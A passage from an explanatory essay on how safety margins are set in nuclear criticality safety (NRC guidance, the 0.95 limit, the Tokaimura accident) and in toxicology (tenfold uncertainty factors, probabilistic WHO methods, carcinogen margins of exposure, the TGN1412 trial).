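In the guide's example, the uncertainty around the fitted line grows with distance from the middle of the data, because a small error in the slope matters more farther out. The line is plotted against the number of hydrogen atoms per atom of uranium-235, a measure of how wet the mixture is. The allowance for this uncertainty is 0.023 at a ratio of 294, near the middle of the data, and 0.030 at 972, the wettest mixture tested. Extending the formula to a mixture twice as wet would give 0.047.

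Even that figure holds only if the trend stays linear. NRC staff warn in *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006) that extrapolating far may introduce new effects on the bias as the physics of the system changes. Sibly and Walker gave much the same warning about bridges.

The 2001 NRC guide therefore limits how far a margin can substitute for evidence. It calls for extra margin when an analysis extends 5 to 10% beyond the tested values. Beyond 10%, the analyst should generally add experiments. If no suitable experiments exist, the plant must justify both the extension and the size of the margin in technical detail.

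Part of that case can come from a sensitivity study. For example, if the experiments used one uranium compound in solution and the plant uses another, the analyst can calculate k for both to see how much the change matters. A program called TSUNAMI scores how similar an experiment is to a planned design. NRC staff took a score of 0.95 as a sign of very high similarity and did not accept a score below 0.90 as evidence of high similarity, though they called these cut-offs tentative. The NRC has also described using TSUNAMI to set "adequately large margins" for relatively dry materials, for which few benchmark experiments exist. Such margins still depend on judgement because the program cannot supply the results of the missing experiments.

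### What the remaining margin covers

After allowing for the bias, its uncertainty and any extrapolation, analysts often subtract another 0.05. The 2006 NRC guidance describes this subcritical margin as an allowance for errors in the calculation of k that are unknown or hard to quantify. Industry names for it include "administrative margin" and "arbitrary margin".

The known errors in calculated k-effective are often much smaller than the usual margin of 0.05. In *Validation of KENO V.a*, Dranga and Masala tested a widely used program with two libraries of nuclear data. With the newer library, the bias was less than 0.002 for most systems. But those systems had already been built and measured, and the margin is meant to cover errors that such comparisons may miss.

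The NRC does not accept a subcritical margin below 0.02 even in the best conditions. The nuclear data are generally known to no better than 1 or 2%, and programs in regular use have contained errors that shifted k by about the same amount. In 2005, for example, the NRC warned plants about a possible error in how KENO V.a, the program that Dranga and Masala tested, handled certain shapes. Past errors therefore give some support for the 0.02 minimum, but we can't tell from them how large the undiscovered errors are.

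For most plants that handle low-enriched uranium, NRC staff had generally accepted 0.05 without a detailed justification. The guidance keeps this practice for plants with a proper validation, enough similar experiments and no unfamiliar materials or technologies. A plant that wants a smaller margin can offer several kinds of argument:

- Its models are dependably pessimistic, for instance because they leave out steel that would absorb neutrons.
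- The experiments are almost identical to the planned design.
- The validation is much stricter than usual.
- The k of the system is unusually insensitive to errors in the data.
- Evidence other than the calculation, such as long experience with the same fuel, shows that the system is subcritical.
- The smaller margin applies only to abnormal conditions that are unlikely to occur.

The NRC rejects purely statistical arguments for a particular margin. Some plants had compared two statistical methods and argued that their margin was large enough to cover the difference between the results. But that comparison cannot reveal an error that neither method accounts for. This licensing rule applies Hansson's point that a calculation cannot correct for its own mistakes.

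Official guidance is less consistent about whether the margin should also cover errors in a plant's operations. The 2001 NRC guide recommends a larger subcritical margin where safety depends on people following procedures, since a lapse could change k by a large amount. According to the 2006 NRC guidance, the margin covers only errors in calculating k, and a plant should handle changes in its process through separate operating limits. The later position seems clearer, because a margin sized for calculation errors may be far too small for a worker's mistake.

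Plants also have a financial reason to want a smaller margin, because it lets them store more material or process it faster. The NRC noticed that plants were requesting smaller margins as they adopted more realistic models. The older, cruder models had often overestimated k by several hundredths, which provided an unofficial extra margin. A plant that improves its model and reduces its stated margin at the same time therefore loses both that extra margin and part of the stated one.

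### The 0.95 rule and its origin

The best-known version of the limit applies to fuel storage at US nuclear power plants. Section 50.68 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Criticality accident requirements*) requires analysts to assume that the racks hold the most reactive fuel allowed, and to show that each result holds with 95% probability at a 95% confidence level.

| Fuel and conditions | Limit on k |
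|---|---|
| Fresh fuel, racks flooded with pure water | 0.95 |
| Fresh fuel, racks filled with the low-density fluid that raises k most | 0.98 |
| Spent fuel, pure water, no reliance on boron | 0.95 |
| Spent fuel, with reliance on boron in the water | 0.95 with the boron, and below 1 without it |

The low-density fluid could be mist or foam from firefighting, which can produce a second peak in k although it contains much less water than a flood. Neither the rule nor the staff memo behind it, Kopp's *Guidance on the Regulatory Requirements for Criticality Analysis of Fuel Storage*, explains why 0.98 is acceptable in one case and 0.95 in the other. In the last row, a plant may count on boron, which absorbs neutrons, to lower k from just under 1 to 0.95. Losing all the boron could remove the whole 0.05 margin, but the fuel would still be subcritical.

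The documents that established these limits contain little about where 0.95 came from. When the NRC adopted section 50.68 in 1998, it explained in *Production and utilization facilities; domestic licensing* that the requirements were generally those it had already used to grant exemptions from an older rule. Kopp cites an NRC letter from 1978 and a review plan from 1981. The only earlier trace is on an engineering forum, where wjmc reported in *Criticality Safety Margin* that a search of the NRC's document archive found a limit of 0.90 in papers from 1962 and proposals for 0.95 by 1968. If that is right, the margin was halved within about six years. Nobody in the discussion could explain the change, and nobody seems to have checked the claim.

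A reply in the same thread, signed by the chair of the committee that writes the US criticality standards, says that those standards deliberately set no fixed margin. He worried that people would apply a number blindly where it was too small. According to the 2006 NRC guidance, there had been "almost no guidance" on how to choose the margin, and different plants had received quite different ones.

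The subcritical margin of 0.05 has no known derivation, but a good deal of experience supports it. A rule of thumb can also gain technical support later. Kopp's memo also included a simple allowance for uncertainty about how k falls as fuel burns in a reactor. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, newer NRC guidance cites the institute's benchmarks as technical grounds for continuing to use the memo.

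### Why 0.05 in k is not 5% of the mass

People who handle fissile material measure it in kilograms or litres, and a margin in k does not translate into these at a fixed rate. A simplified textbook formula for a bare sphere shows why:

*k = k∞ ÷ (1 + a ÷ R²)*

Here R is the radius of the sphere, and *a* is a constant that depends on how far neutrons travel in the material. The symbol k∞ stands for the k of an infinite amount of the material, from which no neutrons could leak. A larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so its k is closer to k∞.

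If k∞ is 1.6, a sphere with a k of 0.95 contains about 82% of the critical mass, so the 0.05 margin in k is a margin of about 18% in mass. If k∞ is 1.1, a sphere with the same k contains about 50% of the critical mass. If k∞ is 0.99, no amount of the material can become critical, but a large enough sphere would still exceed a k of 0.95.

The NRC distinguishes the margin of subcriticality, measured in k, from the margin of safety, measured in whatever could change, such as litres of water. It gives the example of natural uranium in ordinary water, which can have a k close to 1 but never reaches it. It also describes a vessel of dry uranium oxide powder, whose k may be very low, but adding water could be enough to start a chain reaction. A criticality specialist in the forum thread made the same point, writing that one assembly may be unsafe at 0.90 and another completely safe above 0.98.

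### Two batches and two mistakes

Mass is one of several things a plant can control. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Criticality Safety in the Handling of Fissile Material* also lists concentration, shape, the amount of water and the presence of neutron absorbers, and allows plants to control them through equipment or procedures. Where safety depends on limiting mass, an obvious risk is that someone puts a second batch into a vessel that already contains one.

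A limit of 0.95 on k would give little protection if two batches were accidentally combined. In a mixture with a k∞ of 1.6, a batch that just met the limit would contain 82% of the critical mass. Two such batches in a single sphere would contain 1.64 times the critical mass and have a k of about 1.12, far above the narrow band in which delayed neutrons keep the reaction slow.

Plants therefore set a separate mass limit below half the critical mass, commonly 45%. At that limit, a single batch of this mixture would have a k of about 0.79, and a double batch about 0.97. To keep k below 0.95 even with a double batch, a plant would need to reduce the limit to 41%. DOE (1999), a US Department of Energy standard, gives a more cautious example, in which a double batch stays subcritical and only a quadruple batch surrounded by water could become critical.

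The mass limit is one application of the double contingency principle, under which designers arrange a process so that a criticality accident would require at least two unlikely, independent changes at the same time. Kopp explains that, under the same principle, the required analysis need not cover two unlikely, independent accidents at once. For example, an analyst who studies a dropped fuel assembly may assume that the boron is still in the water, because its loss would be a second accident.

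Double contingency measures safety by counting failures, so it works without a precise probability for each one. But it depends heavily on the failures being independent, because two protections that a single cause can remove amount to only one barrier.

### Tokaimura, 1999

On 30 September 1999, workers at JCO's fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, started a chain reaction by pouring uranium solution into a tank. They were preparing fuel, enriched to 18.8%, for an experimental reactor. The limit was 2.4 kilograms of uranium per batch. Over two days the workers put in seven batches, totaling about 16.6 kilograms, and the solution became critical as they poured the last one.

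The shape of the equipment was the second protection in the approved process. The solution should have gone through a tall, narrow column, from which so many neutrons leak that a chain reaction can hardly start. But the company had departed from the approved process for years, having its workers dissolve uranium in steel buckets to save time. The workers then went further and used a wide precipitation tank because it was easier to fill and empty. A jacket of cooling water around the tank reflected neutrons back into the solution.

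After the first burst, heat and bubbles pushed k back towards 1, and the reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours. It ended after other workers drained the cooling water. They then added boric acid to keep the solution subcritical. Two of the three men who had been preparing the solution died from the radiation.

Nobody had miscalculated k. Six batches had stayed subcritical even in the wrong tank, so the permitted batch was only about a seventh of the amount that went critical. A larger subcritical margin, say 0.10, would not have helped, because people were already ignoring the mass limit. The two protections failed together because both depended on the company following its approved process, and the wish to work faster undermined both. The workers had little training in criticality and did not understand the danger.

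The plant's safety case made the outcome worse because JCO and the regulator had concluded that a criticality accident was not credible, so the building had no alarm designed to detect one. US requirements for such alarms apply above 700 grams of uranium-235 or 450 grams of plutonium, according to the eCFR. The tank at Tokaimura held about 3.1 kilograms of uranium-235.

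## Why do toxicologists divide by ten?

Unlike criticality specialists, toxicologists rarely know the point of failure, because it would be unethical to poison volunteers to find the dose at which a chemical begins to harm people. They usually give the chemical to rats or mice instead, find a dose with no apparent effect, and divide it by ten, often several times.

### Finding a dose to start from

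A dose-response curve shows how an effect grows with the dose. The effect might be the share of animals with liver damage or the average weight loss. In a typical study, toxicologists give several groups of animals different doses and compare them with a group that received none. Besides the no-effect level, the study may give a lowest-effect level, which is the lowest tested dose at which they see harm.

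Toxicologists generally assume that a chemical does no harm below some threshold dose, although many make an exception for carcinogens that damage DNA. Hartung (2017), in *Thresholds of Toxicological Concern*, argues that a practical threshold exists even where the probability of harm never reaches zero, because at a low enough dose the added risk cannot be distinguished from the background rate of the disease.

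The no-effect level may lie well above or below the true threshold, partly because it has to be one of the tested doses. If the groups received 1, 10 and 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and only the last group fell ill, the no-effect level is 10, whether harm begins at 12 or at 90. Small groups can also miss an effect. A dose that injures 10% of animals has a 12% chance of injuring none in a group of 20, and a 35% chance in a group of 10. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) reports that some no-effect levels coincide with effects as large as 25%.

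A study with few doses and few animals therefore tends to produce a higher no-effect level, which rewards a company for doing poor research. (A developer who tests an AI model half-heartedly gets a similar reward if the rules take the score at face value.)

The benchmark dose, proposed in 1984, removes much of this incentive. Toxicologists choose a size of response, such as injury to an extra 10% of animals, fit a curve to all the results and find the dose that would produce that response. They then start from the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose. A small or erratic study has a wide interval, so it leads to a lower permitted dose.

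### How one hundred became five tens

In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the no-effect level from a long animal study by 100, a number Martin and colleagues call arbitrary. The factor was meant to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the possibility that chemicals in food reinforce one another's effects. An international committee on food additives endorsed it in 1957 "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary", and said it also covered disease and the difficulty of estimating what people eat.

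By the early 1980s toxicologists explained the safety factor of 100 as two factors of ten, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people. They no longer gave the combined effects of chemicals as a reason for it. In 1981 an international meeting on pesticides decided that these effects didn't require a change of method, because data were scarce and the possible combinations were endless. The factor stayed at 100 even though it was now meant to account for less, which suggests that toxicologists were fitting the reasons to the number.

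The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later added factors for weaknesses in the evidence. It divides the starting dose by the product of all the factors that apply. The result, called a reference dose, is a daily dose that is likely to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) often uses smaller factors.

| Uncertainty factor | What it allows for | EPA's usual full value | ECHA's default |
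|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to human | People may be more sensitive than the test animals | 10 | 10 for rats, 17.5 for mice, 3.5 for dogs |
| Differences among people | Some people are more sensitive than average | 10 | 10 |
| Short to long study | Harm may appear only after years of exposure | 10 | 2 for a 90-day study |
| Lowest-effect to no-effect level | Every tested dose did harm | 10 | 3 |
| Missing data | Nobody has studied, say, the effects on reproduction | 10 | Varies with the gap |

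Regulators often use 3 where 10 seems excessive, because the halfway point between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale is 3.16, or about 3. The factor for differences among people covers variability, and the factor for missing data covers lack of knowledge. The animal-to-human factor covers both, because species differ and toxicologists seldom know by how much for a new chemical.

Perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, shows how the division works. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* starts from a study of exposed workers and takes 4.3 parts per million in air as the lowest-effect level for poorer performance on neurological tests. The data come from people, so the animal-to-human factor drops out. A toxicologist who used a full ten for each of two remaining gaps, from lowest-effect to no-effect level and from average to sensitive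 people, would calculate:

*4.3 ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.043 parts per million*

For a chemical in air, the result is called a reference concentration. If the toxicologist also thought important studies were missing, dividing by another ten would lower it to 0.0043.

### Kinetics and dynamics

In the early 1990s the toxicologist A. G. Renwick split each of the two original tens into a factor for kinetics and a factor for dynamics. Kinetics is how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical, which determines how much of it reaches an organ. Dynamics is how strongly the organ reacts to that amount. Renwick assigned 4 to kinetics and 2.5 to dynamics, which multiply to ten. The International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), a body of the World Health Organization (WHO) and other UN agencies, adopted the scheme in 1994. It kept 4 and 2.5 for the step from animals to people, but split the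 other ten into two equal factors of 3.16.

Renwick based these numbers on limited data. For differences in kinetics among people, he had figures for an artificial sweetener and six drugs, all from healthy adults. In five of the seven cases, the standard deviation was 80% of the mean or less. If the values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80% of the mean, someone at the 99th percentile would be at 2.9 times the mean. Renwick chose 4 because the studies were small. His data on dynamics would have supported a number higher than 2.5. He also admitted that the limited data could justify a factor of ten for just the kinetic difference between animals and people. But he wanted the parts to multiply to 100, so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

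The split is still useful because toxicologists can replace one part with a measurement, which can raise or lower the total factor, and keep the defaults for the rest. Mice clear the antibiotic cefotetan from their blood 35 times as fast as people do. Replacing the default 4 with 35 gives a total of 35 × 2.5 × 10, or 875. For a compound that dogs clear at about a quarter of the human rate, the same calculation gives 6.5.

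### Substances for which ten is too small or too large

Body size alone may explain much of the animal-to-human factor. Small animals burn more energy per kilogram than large ones and generally get rid of chemicals faster. If the whole-body rate rises with body weight to the power 0.75, the correction for dose per kilogram is the ratio of human to animal weight, raised to the power 0.25. The correction is about 7 for a mouse, 4 for a rat and 1.4 for a dog. A factor of ten therefore leaves about 2.5 for all other differences between rats and people, but only about 1.4 for mice.

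Differences between chemicals are much larger than that. One comparison covered 61 cancer drugs. For 37% of them, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the dose patients could tolerate. The figure was 19% for rats and 3% for dogs. Cancer drugs are poor stand-ins for food additives, since doctors inject them into very ill people for short periods and many attack dividing cells directly. Among 12 pesticides given repeatedly, the ratio of animal to human doses ranged from 0.58 to 9.4 and averaged 2.9, so a factor of ten was enough for all 12.

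The evidence on differences among people is just as mixed. For chemicals that everyone breaks down with the same form of an enzyme, kinetic factors of 1.6 to 2.7 would protect 99% of healthy adults, below the default of 3.16. But some enzymes come in several genetic forms, and protecting 99% of people with a slow form would take a factor of 26 for one common enzyme and 52 for another.

Age matters mostly in the first two months of life. A review of 44 drugs compared how long they stay in the bodies of children and adults. In the first week after a premature birth, the drugs stayed more than 3.2 times as long as the adult average in 70% of cases. That fell to 27% of cases between one week and two months, and to zero from then until the age of 18.

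Renwick and a colleague estimated that the default factor for kinetics fails to cover about 9,000 healthy adults in a million, and the default factor for dynamics about 19,000. They estimated that the full factor of ten fails to cover only 162 in a million, because few people are unusually sensitive in both ways. Whether 162 is acceptable depends on the goal, and no law sets a goal. The best-known proposal would allow 10 in a million, with 95% confidence.

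### Are the defaults over-protective?

Many toxicologists and regulators have treated the factor of 100 as a worst case. In 2012 three scientific committees of the European Commission went further and argued that mixtures of chemicals that act in different ways should pose negligible risk if each chemical stays below its own limit.

Martin and colleagues reject both claims. They point out that Renwick described the tens as adequate, not as a worst case, and that toxicologists decades ago stopped counting mixtures among the things the 100 covers. Using what they considered the best available distributions, they calculated that the true ratio between a safe dose for rats and a safe dose for people exceeds 100 for 15 to 20% of chemicals. Estimates from other analyses range from under 5% to nearly 40%. These estimates mostly leave out newborns, the sick and people with slow enzymes. If a mixture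 contains 100 chemicals that each independently injure one person in 10,000, it injures about one person in 100.

One reply is that the calculation starts from a single species, whereas EPA normally uses the most sensitive study it has, whatever the animal, which adds protection that a figure for rats alone omits. The databases may also be unrepresentative because they contain so many drugs, although Martin and colleagues say that nobody can tell which way this biases the result. Gaylor and Kodell (2000), in *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, examined several databases and judged values of ten to be "reasonable and conservative". Most people's exposure to a given chemical may also be far below its limit, in which case a twofold or threefold error in the limit does them no harm.

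Martin and colleagues give good reasons to think that the tenfold factors are not worst-case values. It is harder to conclude that the factors are generally too low, because by the same estimate a combined factor of 100 was enough for about four chemicals in five.

### Why multiplying tens can overstate the total

Suppose ten is a cautious value for each gap, enough for 95% of chemicals. A chemical that needs the full ten for one gap will usually need less for the others. A toxicologist who multiplies four tens is therefore allowing for a chemical that needs an unusually large factor for all four gaps.

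The effect is easy to calculate if each true ratio follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal one. Let the median be 3.16 and the 95th percentile 10. On a base-10 logarithmic scale these are 0.5 and 1, so the 95th percentile is 0.5 above the median. When independent ratios are multiplied, their logarithms add up. The median logarithm of *n* ratios is *n* × 0.5, but the distance from there to the 95th percentile grows only with the square root of *n*:

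*95th percentile of the product = 10^((n + √n) ÷ 2)*

| Number of factors | Product of tens | 95th percentile | Share of chemicals beyond the product of tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 51 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 232 | about 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

Four factors of ten are therefore ten times stricter than one factor of ten would suggest. The level of protection also varies between chemicals for no good reason, since a poorly studied chemical gets a limit that is both lower and much safer.

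Swartout, Price and colleagues (1998), in *A Probabilistic Framework for the Reference Dose (Probabilistic RfD)*, used this approach to compare reference doses that rest on different numbers of factors. In a 1997 draft, Swartout and colleagues got similar results with a slightly different distribution, which never falls below 1. They noted that EPA already limited the problem by using 3,000 for four factors and 10,000 for five. They wrote that anyone who regards a single factor of ten as protective enough should cut the combined factors by a factor of two to three, while anyone who thinks that nothing below 100 is safe for an animal study should leave most of them alone.

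The result assumes that the factors are independent and that ten is the 95th percentile for each. If the same feature of a chemical makes it worse in several ways, the combined factor moves back towards the product of tens. Gaylor and Kodell's databases suggest that a single factor needs to be larger than ten. Their "Rule of 3s" recommends 33 for one factor, 100 for two, 300 for three and 900 for four. By this rule, a single ten is too small, two tens are about right and four are far too strict.

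### The WHO method

A conventional reference dose has no stated probability attached. Chiu (2020) describes it in slides as assumed to be conservative "but unclear by how much". Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, add that when people receive more than the reference dose, regulators can say only that a risk cannot be excluded. Regulators then cannot compare the cost of reducing exposure with the health benefit.

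Chiu and Slob developed their framework alongside an IPCS project that produced guidance for WHO. Regulators first decide how large an effect matters, what share of the population may suffer it and how confident they want to be. For example, they might ask for the dose at which, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of people lose a tenth of their body weight. Toxicologists then replace each fixed factor with a distribution, described by its median and its spread (the 95th percentile divided by the median).

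The perchloroethylene paper applies the method to the same 4.3 parts per million, with a goal of at most 1% of people affected.

| Step | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-effect to no-effect level | 10 | 3 |
| No-effect level to benchmark dose | 1/3 | 4.7 |
| Average to most sensitive 1% of people | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Combined | about 32 | about 11 |

Multiplying the medians gives a best estimate of 4.3 ÷ 32, or 0.13 parts per million. The spreads combine as in the lognormal calculation, where the logarithm of the combined spread is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms. The combined spread is about 11, whereas multiplying the spreads would give 61. Dividing 0.13 by 11 gives a limit of about 0.012 parts per million. Lowering the share of people affected to one in 1,000 would reduce the limit to 0.004.

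The limit of 0.012 is less than a third of the 0.043 obtained by dividing by ten twice, even though the method avoids multiplying cautious numbers together. In the WHO distributions, the factor needed to cover the most sensitive 1% of people has a median of roughly ten and a 95th percentile of about 42, whereas the lognormal calculation above put the median at 3.16. Multiplying default factors overstates the total only if each default is already cautious, and Martin and colleagues dispute that they are.

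The gap between the methods isn't always so large. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, a 2026 paper on the industrial chemical HFPO-DA (GenX), derives a conventional reference dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram per day and a probabilistic one of 0.0005. The probabilistic figure includes no allowance for a short study or for missing data, and a regulator who added either allowance would get a lower dose.

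The distributions also rely on judgement. According to Chiu (2018), *Uncertainty Distributions Assigned for POD and Uncertainty Factors*, past ratios of lowest-effect to no-effect levels mostly reflect how far apart researchers spaced their doses. WHO's experts therefore kept the conventional factor as a best estimate and assumed a threefold spread around it. The intervals are also wide. In Chiu and Slob's examples, the 90% confidence interval for the dose that would affect 1% of people spanned a 40- to 60-fold range.

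The method has spread slowly. The second edition of WHO's *Guidance document on evaluating and expressing uncertainty in hazard characterization* (2017) corrected a calculation error in the first and came with an updated spreadsheet, which experts have since extended to include people's exposure. The European Food Safety Authority describes the approach as a possible refinement in its *Guidance on risk–benefit assessment of foods*. According to the GenX paper, EPA has not yet written a probabilistic approach into its rules.

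### Answers that cannot wait

Clausen and Cantwell use a fictional chemical to show how far the default rule can go beyond the evidence. In a study of rats, the no-effect level for blindness is 4 milligrams per kilogram, and the 95% confidence range for the highest dose that doesn't blind rats is 2 to 7.3. In another study, people are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats, also with 95% confidence.

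Under the default rule, a toxicologist divides 4 by ten and treats any dose below 0.4 as safe. The data show only that the highest harmless dose in people is between about 0.15 (2 ÷ 13) and 33 (7.3 ÷ 0.22), with at least 90% confidence. The rule treats a dose of 0.3 as safe, although the data do not rule out that it blinds people.

The example is a little unfair to toxicologists, who would normally divide by another ten to allow for differences among people. That would give 0.04, well below the bottom of the range. But a full statistical analysis would also have to include those differences, which would widen the range. With fewer data, the range would also widen, but the rule would still give the same answer.

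Regulators often have to decide whether a dose is acceptable before the evidence is complete, so they have to guess. Clausen and Cantwell see safety factor rules as policy decisions about how to guess in such cases, and they do not conclude that toxicologists should abandon the rule of dividing by ten. Relying on such a rule means accepting a risk of unknown size, so any verdict that a dose is safe enough is provisional. Better data could also lower the limit. If a new study showed that people were much more sensitive than rats to a chemical, the factor would have to rise above ten even though the uncertainty had shrunk.

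## What do these fields do when they cannot locate the point of failure?

A toxicologist who sets a limit by dividing a dose by ten has at least found a dose that seemed harmless to some animal. That dose may mean very little if the studies are limited or the animal lacks the cells that the chemical acts on. Some chemicals may have no harmless dose. Specialists can handle such cases in several ways, including declining to set a limit.

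### Declining to set a limit

If EPA applied a full factor of ten for each of the five gaps in the evidence, the combined uncertainty factor would be 100,000. EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) calls that inappropriate. It recommends a total of no more than 3,000, and advises against deriving a reference dose when four or more gaps each need a full ten. The reason given is that the data are probably insufficient to derive a dose when uncertainty is at its maximum for all five gaps, and may be insufficient when it is at its maximum for four.

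Suppose the only study of a solvent lasted 90 days, used rats and found liver damage at every dose. The toxicologist needs a factor of 10 for each of four gaps: from rats to people, from average to sensitive people, from a short study to a lifetime, and from a harmful dose to a harmless one. The total is 10,000, which exceeds the limit of 3,000. But if the damage at the lowest dose was slight, the toxicologist might justify a factor of 3 for the last gap. The total would then be 3,000, and the agency could publish a reference value.

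Whether a chemical gets a reference dose can therefore depend on one judgement about how severe the damage was. The panel wanted a written justification for every factor, which makes it harder to reduce a factor from ten to three just to get under the limit. The previous maximum was 10,000 for chemicals that people swallow and 3,000 for those they inhale, and the panel recommended 3,000 for both. No experiment shows that 3,000 is the right limit. The panel's report was a review and did not bind the agency.

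When assessors refuse to name a safe dose, what happens to the chemical depends on the law's default. A new pesticide stays off the market if the law forbids chemicals without an approved limit. Where the law permits chemicals until a limit is set, a pollutant can stay in the groundwater because regulators have no limit to enforce.

### Carcinogens with no assumed threshold

Some carcinogens damage DNA directly. A single altered cell can in principle grow into a tumour, so regulators do not assume that any dose of such a chemical is free of risk. Animal studies are too small to show whether a low dose is safe. A typical long-term study has about 50 animals per group, and EPA puts the smallest effect it can detect at around 10%, while regulators worry about lifetime risks of one in 100,000 or less.

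One way across this gap is to draw a straight line. Toxicologists take the benchmark dose, here the lower confidence limit on the dose that gives an extra 10% of animals tumours, and assume that risk falls in proportion to the dose from there down to zero:

*estimated risk = 0.1 × dose ÷ benchmark dose*

If risk is proportional to dose, the estimated risk at one ten-thousandth of the benchmark dose is one in 100,000. American regulators commonly make this assumption and treat the result as an upper estimate, because cells repair much of the damage to their DNA and the true risk may be far lower. If risk rose with the square of the dose instead, the same exposure would give a risk of one in a billion, which is 10,000 times lower. The study gives almost no help in choosing between the two curves, because at a tenth of the benchmark dose they predict tumours in an extra 1% and 0.1% of animals,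 and a group of 50 is too small to reveal either increase.

European regulators used to advise simply keeping exposure to carcinogens as low as reasonably achievable. That advice is little help in deciding which substance to deal with first, because it ignores how potent a carcinogen is and how much of it people eat. In 2005 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adopted the margin of exposure, which is the benchmark dose divided by people's estimated intake. According to EFSA's *Assessing the safety of genotoxic and carcinogenic impurities*, a margin of 10,000 or more is generally of low concern if it is based on an animal study. Substances with such margins get low priority, according to *Risk assessment of genotoxic and carcinogenic substances to be harmonised* from BfR, Germany's federal risk assessment institute.

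The 10,000 is 100 multiplied by 100. The first 100 is the traditional factor for differences between animals and people and among people. The second covers differences among people in how well their cells repair DNA and control their own division. It also allows for the benchmark dose itself causing tumours and for the unknown dose-response curve below it.

Acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy food, falls well short of this margin. Its benchmark dose is about 0.17 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and an average European adult takes in about 0.0004, so the margin is about 425. By the straight-line method, that means a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 4,000.

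Regulators do not call one ten-thousandth of the benchmark dose a safe dose, because they have not assumed that a safe dose exists. A margin of exposure describes people's existing intake and helps to rank it against others. EFSA stresses that the margin does not quantify the risk. The British committee report *Risk characterisation methods* sorts margins into bands, but still recommends keeping exposure as low as reasonably practicable in every band. European regulators also do not accept a large margin as a reason to deliberately add such a carcinogen to food.

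ILSI Europe (2006), a research body with industry members, says the method has the advantage of avoiding "numerical risk estimates of unknown reliability". The advantage is partly presentational, since anyone can convert a margin of 10,000 into a risk of one in 100,000 by assuming that risk is proportional to dose, but a regulator who publishes only the margin makes no claim about the shape of the dose-response curve.

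The margin also depends on how regulators estimate intake. EFSA described the method as using best estimates, but the Food Standards Agency (2013), its British counterpart, notes that intake figures often use plausible worst cases. If the worst case is five times the best estimate, a substance with a margin of 20,000 under the best estimate has a margin of 4,000 under the worst case, and only the first is above the threshold.

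### TGN1412 and the wrong animal

Both methods need an animal that reacts to the chemical roughly as people do. A 2006 drug trial in London went badly wrong because the test animals had not reacted to the drug the way people did.

TGN1412 was an antibody drug that the company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It attached to CD28, a receptor on white blood cells called T cells, and activated them without the other signal they normally need. On 13 March 2006 a contract research company gave it to six healthy men and gave a placebo to two others. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that all six treated men had severe inflammation throughout the body within 90 minutes. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but two needed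 intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of these had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

The dose had looked very cautious because monkeys had tolerated 500 times as much every week for four weeks (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*). TeGenero chose cynomolgus monkeys because the antibody bound to their CD28 about as strongly as to human CD28. But immunologists later found that effector memory T cells carry CD28 in people and not in these monkeys. These cells almost certainly released the surge of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation, that made the volunteers ill.

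The monkeys therefore could not show this reaction at any dose, because they lacked the cells that produce it. Their no-effect level was valid for monkeys, but dividing it by 10 or by 500 could not make it informative about this reaction.

This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, points out that the other end of the antibody also has to engage receptors before the cells respond, and describes the role of that end as underestimated. The monkey tests also gave a weak warning, since Attarwala reports that some cytokines rose moderately in treated animals, though none became ill.

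Investigators and drug companies responded by changing the starting point of the calculation from the highest dose an animal can take without harm to the lowest dose that should have any effect in people, called the minimum anticipated biological effect level. Sims calculated both doses for TGN1412 on behalf of an industry task force in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*.

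| Starting point | Step | Dose (mg per kg of body weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in monkeys | No-effect level | 50 |
| | Equivalent human dose, adjusted for body surface | 16 |
| | Divided by the usual safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
| | Divided by 160 instead, the dose volunteers received | 0.1 |
| Effect in people | Lowest concentration that made human T cells multiply in the laboratory | about 0.003 |
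| | Antibody occupies no more than about 10% of CD28 receptors | about 0.001 |

The last row comes from a short calculation. A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram puts about 18.7 nanomoles of antibody into each litre of plasma, some 20 times the amount of CD28 available. The share of receptors that the antibody occupies depends on how much of it remains free and on the concentration at which half the receptors would be full, which is 1.88 nanomoles per litre:

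*share occupied = free antibody ÷ (free antibody + 1.88)*

With 17.8 nanomoles left free, the share of receptors occupied is 90%. That is far too much for a first dose of a drug that activates a receptor, though it might suit one that blocks a receptor, because blocking only a few may achieve little. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* likewise puts the volunteers' dose close to the one that stimulates the immune system most. At 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, the share occupied falls to about 6%.

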